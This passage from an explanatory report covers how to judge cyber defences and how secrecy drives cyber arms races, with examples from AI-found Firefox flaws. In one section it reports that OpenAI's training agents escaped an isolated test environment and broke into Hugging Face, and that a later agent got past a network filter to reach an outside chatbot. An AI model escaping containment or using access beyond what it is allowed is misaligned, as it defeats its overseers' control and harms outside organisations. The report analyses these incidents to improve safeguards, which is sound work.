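The best budget here is $600,000, or 60% of the expected loss, well above Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37%. Their assumption of diminishing returns fails because closing the first few holes achieves little while many others remain open. Willemson notes that Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions to the limit by dropping that assumption. The step-by-step method in *Investing in Cybersecurity* also fails. A manager using it would see that the first $100,000 saves only $3,000 and would spend nothing, although spending $600,000 would leave the company about $255,000 better off.

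## Judging whether defences are adequate before an attack

All the budgets in the previous section depend on the chance that an attack succeeds, which nobody can observe directly. Experience helps little in estimating it. Herley (2016) explained in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that although a break-in shows that a system was insecure, no observation shows that a system is secure, because one with an undiscovered flaw looks the same from outside as one with none.

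This asymmetry affects the advice that organisations pay for. If a consultant tells the hospital that a new firewall is sufficient to protect its patient records, a single theft of records from behind the firewall would prove the consultant wrong. But suppose the consultant calls the firewall necessary, meaning that the hospital can't be secure without it. To refute that, someone would have to find a hospital that is secure without the firewall, and nobody can observe that a hospital is secure. If a hospital without one has had no trouble, the consultant can reply that the attack hasn't come yet. Herley says he used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by the same reasoning this doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer.

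Security measures therefore accumulate, since every new attack is a reason to add one and no event is a reason to drop one. Defenders also can't rank measures that rest on untestable claims. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most. Mathematical proofs don't solve the problem, because they start from assumptions about what an attacker can do. A programmer can prove that the repaired photo library never copies more than 256 bytes of caption, but the proof doesn't cover a thief who has a nurse's password.

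### How much a quiet year shows

A year without a breach may mean that the defences are good or that nobody attacked. Suppose the hospital's managers think an attack on their records is equally likely to have a 12.5% or a 50% chance of success. If someone attacks every year, three years without a breach raise the probability that the lower figure is correct from 50% to 84%. If someone attacks only one year in ten, the same three years raise it to just 53%. Managers who cut the budget after three years without a breach need to know whether anyone attacked during that time. A log of failed attempts helps, though it omits those nobody noticed.

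One reply to Herley is that security comes in degrees. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) wrote that one can't call something secure but may be able to say how secure it is compared with something else. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospitals that take three months to install patches are breached within a year, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar hospitals that take two weeks. This is good evidence that faster patching cut the risk by more than half against that year's attackers, though it doesn't show that any hospital is secure.

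Herley accepts comparisons of this kind when they find a difference. He objects that when they find none, supporters of the measure can always explain the result. They can say that the measure hasn't been needed yet, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have used an easier route, so nobody tried the one the measure blocks, or that the attack may be too rare to study. If one user in a million falls victim each year, confirming that a measure halves the risk would take roughly 50 million users with the measure and 50 million without it. There aren't enough hospitals in the world to compare defences against rare, catastrophic attacks this way.

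Herley's partial answer is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Nobody can refute the claim that a barrier between the hospital's office computers and its patient records "improves security". The hospital could instead claim that a test team with a week's control of an office computer will not reach the records, which would be proved false if the team got through. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a similar lesson from the philosophy of science, suggesting that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

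### Waiting for an attack to reveal the weakest point

A defender can also wait for a real attack and learn from it. Böhme and Moore (2010) showed that this can be rational in a model called the iterated weakest link. The defender owns something valuable that attackers can reach in several ways, and knows the price of blocking each one. The defender estimates what each attack would cost an attacker but may rank them in the wrong order, while the attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the defender decides which defences to buy. The attacker then uses the cheapest way in that is still open, if it is profitable. The defender sees which way in was used and can block it before the next round.

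Their numerical example has 25 ways to attack the system. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the attacker gains that amount, only the eleven cheapest attacks could at least break even. A defender who knows all the costs therefore buys eleven defences and suffers no attacks. The table shows what happens as the defender becomes less sure of the costs.

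| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought with one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender that can buy defences only once adds an extra one to be safe if it is slightly unsure, but buys none if it is very unsure, because it can't tell which are worth their price. A defender that can buy more later starts with fewer, accepts some attacks and blocks the routes they reveal. At an uncertainty of 1, this plan allows more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%. A breach therefore doesn't prove that the victim was negligent, because it can be a side effect of a sensible plan.

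When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and to purchases where the buyer doesn't present the card. Losses on those purchases rose much further than the banks had forecast, and many banks then began giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

Waiting works only if the first losses are small. Suppose the hospital has ten possible weak points that cost $100,000 each to fix. Three are easy enough to attract criminals, but the hospital doesn't know which three. Fixing all ten costs $1 million, while waiting for three minor breaches at $150,000 each and then fixing only those three weak points costs $750,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as a breach costs less than about $233,000. If a breach costs $8 million, as in the earlier budget example, waiting costs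 more than $24 million. If one such loss would force the hospital to close, it would have no chance to fix its weak points afterwards.

For waiting to save money, the attacks also have to come one at a time. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same system, which has ten weak points, and a breach costs each hospital $500,000. Fixing everything in advance would cost the group $100 million. If criminals try each of the three easy routes on one hospital first, and it warns the other 99 in time, waiting costs the group $31.5 million in breaches and fixes. If criminals attack all 100 at once each time, waiting costs $180 million. WannaCry hit many organisations at once, and AI agents could do the same, so a warning from the first victim may come too late.

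Finally, defenders have to notice the attack and hear about attacks on others. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, most cyberattacks never become public, and the US Department of Justice has found that people report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If a spy quietly copies the hospital's records for five years, the hospital has no reason to fix anything. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, so waiting may cost the hospital the least money but still leave its patients worse off.

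The less a defender knows about its weak points, the stronger the case for waiting. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include security work during a program's development, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive. Testing a finished system can also reduce the uncertainty, though how much depends on the test.

### Penetration tests and bug bounties

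A successful penetration test proves that an attacker has a route in. The value of a failed test depends on how hard the team tried and where it was allowed to look. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker could get from the internet to the patient records, and that a test team would find an existing route four times out of five. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. But the hospital may exclude half of its systems from the test, such as scanners and drug pumps that staff are afraid to disturb. If the team would then find an existing route only two times out of five, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 38%.

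*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that defenders often run AI penetration-testing tools within a narrow scope or a short period, with no active defences in place, and that attackers use different tools. Criminals also don't keep to a test's limits. A clean result therefore shows only that the tool found no way in under the test's conditions. A successful attack on undefended systems may also exaggerate the danger, because alert staff might have stopped it.

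A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. It runs all year and attracts people with varied skills, so it can turn up flaws that a small hired team would miss. If a large reward for breaking into a product goes unclaimed, that is some evidence that the product is hard to break into. But perhaps few people looked, or someone found a flaw and sold it for more. Repeated reports of one flaw, as in Anand's case, suggest that attackers could have found it too.

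AI makes past testing weaker evidence that a program is secure, because a program that people searched for years without finding flaws may not withstand a search by AI tools. XBOW's automated tester has already reached first place in the rankings of a bug-bounty platform. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox, although the browser has long had a bounty programme and its own team searching for flaws.

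### Simulated attacks on networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a person or model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI uses two to measure how far models can get without human help, and Mythos Preview had completed both by May 2026. This matters to the hospital because it can't tell from a list of flaws whether an attacker can combine them, move between machines and reach the patient records.

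According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, the best models complete every step of these ranges on only some of their attempts. That is often enough for an attacker who can try again. A model that succeeds in a hypothetical 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and make the next one harder.

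The simulated ranges have no live defenders, so a model that sets off alarms at every step can do as well as one that nobody would notice. Real networks are also more complex than simulated ones. A model's success on a range is therefore better evidence of the risk to a small clinic where nobody watches the network than to a bank with analysts on duty overnight. Range results can also understate what an attacker could do with more time or computing power than the testers allowed.

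Ranges also become less useful once the best models complete them, because evaluators can no longer distinguish a model that barely succeeds from one that could do something much harder. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, AISI had a third, unpublished range that the models of the time had not solved. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends adding active defences and setting AI attackers against AI defenders.

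AISI's results describe the attacker's ability. To test its own defences, the hospital would need to run a model against a copy of its network while its own staff watch the alarms. It could then measure how far the model gets and how long the staff take to notice, which it can't learn from a public range.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

A search produces a list of the flaws it found, but the hospital also wants to know how many it missed. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish, can estimate this from two searches. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another team, working separately on the same version, finds 50. Twenty flaws are on both lists. The first team therefore found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 40 flaws imply a total of 100:

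estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could easily move the estimated total by 20 in either direction.

The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams that use the same AI model tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams that each search a different half of the program reduce the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. In the table, the two searches always find 40 and 50 flaws, and only the overlap changes.

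| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (same model) | 58 | about 63 | about 5 |
| 20 (independent) | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 (different parts of the program) | 85 | 400 | 315 |

If the program contains 100 flaws, the teams with the same model would believe that about five remained when there were actually 42.

Even when the searches are independent, the estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws are so easy that every search finds them, while any search has only a 10% chance of finding each of the other 70. Each team then finds about 37 flaws, 30 of them easy, and the estimated total is only about 45. The teams also have to check their findings for false alarms before making the estimate, because false alarms that appear on only one list push it up.

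Two searches with the same model give too low an estimate of the total number of flaws, but the estimate may be about right for the flaws that model can find. This is still useful, because attackers who use the same model are likely to miss the same flaws as the defenders. The danger comes from attackers who use a different or newer model.

### What later searches of Firefox found

Firefox has an unusually full public record of repeated AI searches for vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. It shipped fixes for all 22 in version 148. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reported that version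 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Someone who had judged Firefox by the first search would have badly underestimated how many flaws remained. Mozilla credits the increase both to the better model and to large improvements in how its staff steered the models, ran many searches at once and filtered out false alarms. It had built its own harness after Anthropic's first reports, and had already used it to find many more flaws with Opus 4.6. The difference between the two searches therefore reflects changes in the whole search process, including the model.

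Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 internally. Those 111 were split roughly equally among Mythos findings fixed in other versions, findings from other models, and findings from older techniques such as feeding the browser malformed input. The older techniques were therefore still finding bugs that the models had not reported first.

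Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that it was becoming possible to find them all. He told Wired that automated techniques could now cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", as Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He reasons that programmers design Firefox in parts that people can understand, and that Mythos had found only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found. This supports the claim that models can find every kind of flaw, but it doesn't show that they have found every flaw. Two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet run out of bugs to find.

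Searches in the autumn found more flaws in Firefox. Version 159, released in late October, fixed 167 security flaws found with help from OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. The 81 may be among the 167, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Even the smaller figure shows that AI could still find flaws in Firefox after six months of intensive searching.

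The fall from 271 to 167 doesn't establish that the supply of flaws is running out. Capture-recapture can't test this, because Mozilla had patched the first set before the later search, so the two lists could not overlap. When biologists remove animals after catching them, they can estimate how many remain by comparing successive catches. Similarly, if one search finds 60 flaws and an equally thorough search of the repaired program finds 30, each search is probably finding half of what is there, and about 30 flaws remain. For Firefox, though, the later search used different models, and nobody outside knows how much effort went into each search. A stronger model can raise the count and a briefer search can lower it, whether or not the supply is shrinking.

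Developers also keep adding code. If most of the 167 flaws were already in version 150, the April search missed them. If most arrived later, the April search may have been thorough, but Mozilla will have to repeat it indefinitely. The date each flaw entered the code would show which is true. In May Mozilla planned to start scanning every change as developers submit it, which would catch new flaws before release but would not show whether the April search missed old ones.

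Public vulnerability catalogues are a poor guide to the trend. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory-safety flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE number and now publishes a separate advisory for each. Firefox 150 had three such groups, covering 316 bugs in total. Under the new practice, the same work could produce about a hundred times as many entries with no change in the browser's security.

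The number of flaws in a browser also doesn't measure how many ways an attacker can get in. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely reach the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs to exploit several flaws in a row. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making the prototypes in the browser's most privileged process unchangeable by default. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it found many attempts to use the same method, all of which failed. This is better evidence of security than a year without known attacks, because Mozilla knows that a capable attacker tried this route and that the defence stopped it.

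### Safeguards before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents had to escape from a supposedly isolated test environment before they could break into Hugging Face in July 2026. If no agent had escaped before, that could have been because the barriers were strong, but it could equally have been because the agents were too weak to escape or had no reason to try. The breach showed that the barriers were not sufficient for these agents on this task.

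Detection failed as well. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Barriers that sometimes fail may be acceptable if staff notice within minutes and can shut everything down, but a week's delay is too long for that safeguard to work.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI stopped the run. The new controls were not sufficient either. They may have been better than the old ones, since sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company. But the two incidents involved different tasks, so we can't tell from them how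 much the controls improved.

OpenAI could compare the old and new environments directly by running the same agents on the same task in a copy of each, with a decoy in place of Hugging Face. If agents escaped from the old environment in 8 of 20 runs and from the new one in 1 of 20, OpenAI would have good evidence of improvement against those agents. The old environment is useful because the agents are known to be able to escape from it. If they escaped from neither copy, the test would not have recreated the original danger, and OpenAI would learn nothing about the new controls.

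A rehearsal could also have exposed a gap in Hugging Face's own defences. If its staff had practised an investigation with realistic attack data, they would have run into the commercial models' refusals before the emergency.

### A standard that a test can refute

A hospital can make narrow claims about its defences that a test could refute, instead of claiming to be "secure", which nobody can test. It might claim that staff would shut out a criminal group with one staff password and the best available open-weight model before the group reached the patient records, and that staff could restore the records within 24 hours if they were lost anyway. It should also give the date by which it will test both claims again.

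Naming the attacker makes clear which attackers the standard doesn't cover. A state with a stockpile of zero-days may still get in, and the hospital may decide that it can't afford to prevent this. The promise to restore the records reduces some of that risk, since backups work no matter who destroyed the originals. Backups don't help if the attacker publishes the records, so the hospital must decide separately which data to keep at all.

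The time limit has to reflect the attacker's speed, so a hospital could fall below its standard without introducing any new flaws. If an attacker needs ten hours to get from the stolen password to the records, and staff need four hours to notice and one more to cut off access, the defence works with five hours to spare. If an AI agent can do the same in three hours, the same staff and tools would cut off access two hours too late.

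One exercise in which staff stop the test team is weak evidence that defences are adequate. Even if staff stop the team in ten out of ten exercises, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 exercises without a failure, and the result holds for real attacks only if the exercises resemble them. Human test teams are too expensive for that many exercises, but AI agents could run most of them on a copy of the network.

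How soon to retest depends on how fast attackers improve. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months. As a rough rule, a hospital that passes a test against the best closed model in December should therefore test again by April, before an open-weight model of the same strength is likely to be available. It should retest sooner if an unusually capable model appears or if it makes a large change to its network.

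Exercises like these can also provide a reason to drop a measure, which Herley found missing. The hospital can switch off one of its protections in the copied network and repeat the attacks. To test a backup protection, it should also switch off the main barrier, because the backup matters only when that barrier fails. If the attackers get no further and staff notice them just as quickly, the hospital has grounds to spend that money elsewhere.

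## How secrecy and uncertainty lead to arms races

The hospital can rehearse an attack with the strongest model it can get, but a state preparing for its rivals has to guess what they could do, because it has never seen their best models or stockpiles. If it can't tell whether its defences would hold, it adds to them, and often adds offensive capabilities as well. Its rivals notice some of this work but can't tell how much is defensive, so they do the same. Two states can end up in an arms race this way even if neither wants to attack the other.

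### Why defence looks like attack

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for this problem, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, while states often can't protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country with a coast.

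According to Jervis, the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Even a peaceful state then has to buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and has a reason to strike first in a crisis. If defending is easier and the two kinds of force can be told apart, peaceful states can arm without frightening each other. A line of forts, for example, can protect a border but can't invade a neighbour. Leaders' beliefs also matter. Before the First World War, leaders thought attackers had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, although the technology of the time favoured defenders.

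Some computer defences, like forts, protect a state without making any other country less safe. Getting a photo library patched and keeping backups of hospital records are examples. Jervis also counts weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, and a zero-day fits that description because the target can block it after learning of it. Defence and offence are harder to tell apart during the search for flaws, because an agency uses the same analysts, models and computers whether it plans to report a flaw or exploit it. A rival can see the patch when it comes out, but it can't see which flaws the agency found and kept secret.

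States also break into each other's networks when they have no plan to attack. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) explains that attacking a particular power grid takes long preparation. The attacker has to get in, study the equipment and adapt the attack code to it, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a future war has to start in peacetime. Other intrusions are defensive, because a state can protect itself better if it knows what a rival is planning. But any state that finds an intruder in an important network has to take it seriously, because the access needed to spy is often enough to wipe the machines.

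Buchanan's example of a defensive intrusion comes from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA's defenders wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers who had been breaking into American networks, so the agency's own hackers got into five of the computers the group worked from. They found information on future targets, including senior White House officials, and the source code of new tools, which helped the defenders recognise and block attacks. If the Chinese hackers had discovered the NSA in their machines, they could hardly have known that it was there to protect American networks.

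The United States has also had to judge why a rival broke into its networks. In February 2024 its cybersecurity agencies announced that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for spying. Dustin Volz of the *Wall Street Journal* (2025) reported that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in December 2024, which the Americans present took as a warning. China may therefore have wanted to attack in a war or to deter the United States from joining one, and the intruders would need the same access for either purpose.

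### How overestimates raise the level of arms

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives them for two nations with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

Here k is how strongly the first nation reacts to the second's arms, α is how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g is its grievance, meaning the arms it would add even if the rival had none. The letters l, β and h have the same roles for the second nation.

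If the two sides are alike, each settles at x = g/(α − k). Suppose reaction (k) is 0.5, restraint (α) is 1 and grievance (g) is 1. Each side then settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. At that level, each side wants to add 1 unit in response to its rival's 2 units and another 1 because of its grievance, but the burden of its own 2 units makes it want to cut 2, so its level stays the same.

If each side hides its arms and the other overestimates them by 80%, each reacts to 1.8 times the true figure. This raises the effective reaction from 0.5 to 0.9, and arms settle at 10.

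| How far each side overestimates the other | Effective reaction | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 100% or more | 1 or more | none |

Arms levels rise more steeply as the sides overestimate each other more, doubling when both sides' overestimates go from 80% to 90%. Once each side's reaction to the other is as strong as its restraint, arms grow without limit. An error by one side is enough to affect both. If only one side overestimates by 80%, it settles at about 3.5, and its well-informed rival settles at about 2.7 because it is reacting to a real build-up.

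A high level also takes longer to reach. If the equations measure time in years, two sides that start at 2 and begin to overestimate each other by 80% take about seven years to get halfway to 10. During those years, it would be hard to tell from the figures whether the race would level off.

Two sides can enter an arms race even when they feel goodwill towards each other. Suppose reaction is 1.5, restraint is 1 and grievance is −1, where the negative value represents goodwill. If each side starts with less than 2 units of arms, both disarm, but if each starts with more than 2, both build without limit. Richardson thought people often mistook this kind of defensive reaction for aggression.

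Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances were reacting to each other, the total should have grown faster as it got larger. The yearly increases did lie close to a straight line when plotted against the total, but there were only four of them. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can grow in the same way for internal reasons, such as pressure from an arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third country.

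Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals' military budgets. Smith writes that India and Pakistan seemed to fit the pattern from 1962 to 1997, but that it did not hold after that. Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They are a poor tool for forecasting a cyber arms race, especially since nobody has a unit for counting cyber weapons. They are useful for showing how much a mistake about the other side can matter when both sides act on it.

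### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States made such a mistake twice in the 1950s. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union led Western observers to believe it had a large fleet of long-range bombers. The next year, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the bombers at one Soviet airbase, and analysts estimated the whole fleet by assuming that other bases held similar numbers, but the entire fleet was at that one base. Fear of a "bomber gap" helped justify a huge expansion of the US bomber force, which peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft.

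The "missile gap" followed in 1957, when a government committee and the Air Force greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Even the CIA's lower estimates, which showed the United States clearly ahead, were well above the true number. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers, but the Soviet Union had only about four.

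Better photographs corrected both estimates but didn't reverse the spending, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Self-interest contributed to the errors as well as secrecy, because the Air Force, which produced some of the highest estimates, would also receive the new bombers and missiles. An agency or security firm that estimates a rival's AI capabilities today may have the same interest in a high figure.

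Bombers and launch sites are large enough to photograph, but a stockpile of exploits fits on a memory stick, and satellite images of a data centre don't show whether the models inside it are writing exploits. Errors as large as those of the 1950s could therefore last longer.

### A game of stockpiling or patching

In Richardson's model, nations can only add or remove arms, but a state that finds a vulnerability can also get it patched. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two rival states that use the same software. One state finds a flaw and either stockpiles it or reports it, in which case the maker immediately patches it for everyone. If the finder keeps the flaw, the other state may find it too and face the same choice, and neither state knows whether it was first.

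If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the gain and loss cancel out. While the flaw stays secret, criminals may also exploit it, so both states lose between 0 and 1 from the harm to society. If either state reports the flaw, both get 0.

The table shows what one state can expect on average when both states are equally skilled, the second has an even chance of rediscovering the flaw, and the social cost is 0.2.

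| | If the rival reports its finds | If the rival stockpiles its finds |
|---|---|---|
| The state reports | 0 | −0.3 |
| The state stockpiles | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The +0.2 is what the state gets on average when it stockpiles and the rival reports. A quarter of the time, the state finds the flaw and the rival never does. The state then gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a quarter of that is 0.2. Each side does better by stockpiling, whatever the other does, so both stockpile and end up with −0.2, although they would each have got 0 if both had reported the flaw.

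Both states keep stockpiling as long as the social cost is below one third. Above that, one does better to report, but the other still stockpiles. Mutual reporting is stable only if the social cost is 1, equal to the whole advantage from the flaw. Moore and colleagues explain that if a state's rival always reports, any open flaw the state finds is one the rival hasn't found yet, so the state can keep it without much fear.

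Evenly matched states are the most likely to stockpile. A clearly less skilled state rarely knows of a flaw that its rival doesn't, but it still suffers the social harm of keeping the flaw secret, so it does better to report it. A state that overestimates its rival's skill may therefore report flaws it would otherwise have kept, which is the opposite of the effect in Richardson's equations. Fear leads to an arms race only if the state responds by building more weapons instead of getting more flaws patched.

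In a second version of the game, the states can use a flaw they find to attack. If they are evenly matched, both keep the flaw for an attack. A state that is more likely than its rival to strike first also keeps it, however skilled the rival is.

Moore and colleagues also treat the chance of rediscovery as a separate number, r. Their first game implies that two equally skilled states both stockpile as long as the social cost is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). The last column of the table shows how much a state gains by stockpiling while its rival reports, again with a social cost of 0.2.

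| Chance that the rival finds the same flaw | Highest social cost at which both stockpile | Gain from stockpiling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At 10%, close to the rate they cite for Windows, both states stockpile unless the social cost is very high. If AI models lead both states to the same flaws, a secret flaw is worth less, and each state is less tempted to break a promise to report it. A small penalty could then be enough to make them keep the promise, although without one each state would still rather break it.

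The game is a simplification in which there are only two states, every attack succeeds and patches are instant. Patching in 2026 is slow, so a state could report a flaw and still use it for weeks against unpatched machines. The state would then give up less by reporting than it does in the game, but reporting would also protect its own people less.

### Whether openness calms a race

Rivals can slow an arms race by revealing what they have, but only if they have been overestimating each other. In the example from Richardson's equations, both had guessed too high, so learning the truth would bring both sides down from 10 to 2. If each had underestimated the other by 40%, arms would have settled at about 1.4, and learning the truth would raise them to 2.

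*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can skimp on safety to go faster, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. In the model, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which is another way openness can add to the danger.

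A version with two teams shows how this happens. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose each team thinks a win by its rival would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead without losing. The risk is then 90% with a lead of 0.1 and 20% with a lead of 0.8. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

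*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) separates two effects of discovering how close a race is. Rivals that discover they are close take more risks, while a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. Both effects are stronger when a small lead makes winning almost certain. In the paper's two-team example, openness lowers the risk whenever the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

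Relations between the teams may matter more than what they know. If each team considered a safe win by its rival half as good as its own, the risk in the example would fall from 67% to 42% when the teams have full information, and from 50% to zero when they have none.

In both models of racing, someone finishes first and the disaster is an accident with the AI itself. These models suit laboratories that are deciding how long to test an AI model before release. No state finishes first in stockpiling vulnerabilities, so Richardson's equations and the stockpiling game suit that case better. Whether openness helps therefore depends on what a state reveals. A rival may relax if it learns that the state's stockpile is small, but it may speed up if it learns that its own AI models are only two months behind.

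### Competition between laboratories

GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have built it in response. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI also opened its trusted-access programme to thousands of people. This is more likely to have been a reaction, because a company can make that decision in days, but OpenAI may have planned the expansion anyway.

AI companies would build models that can find software flaws even if they had no rivals. Models get better at finding flaws as they get better at reading and writing code, an ability the companies sell to ordinary programmers. Competition probably affects when companies release a model and how long they test it more than whether they build it.

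Copying is a more direct response to a competitor's model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April a White House memorandum accused China of deliberate campaigns on an industrial scale. The rivalry with China also led three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to begin sharing information about such attempts.

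The accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. The exchanges Anthropic described concerned reasoning, coding and similar skills, not hacking in particular, and cheap copying has an obvious commercial motive. But a model that is better at coding is usually better at hacking too, so copying can shorten the head start that restricted access gives defenders, even if the copiers never think about cyberattacks.

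### Rivalry between the United States and China

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check the account. If the account is accurate, it shows that one side used AI offensively, but does not show that it was reacting to the other. The group would have had a reason to use Claude even if the United States had no offensive programme, because spies adopt whatever tools work.

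American spending is more explicitly linked to China. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations as part of a package to strengthen the US military command for the Indo-Pacific. It also provided $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI. The Next Web cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers are helping the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly for operations against networks in China and Iran. The report relies on unnamed sources, but Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility that it is true, so it could prompt the same response as a real programme even if it is false.

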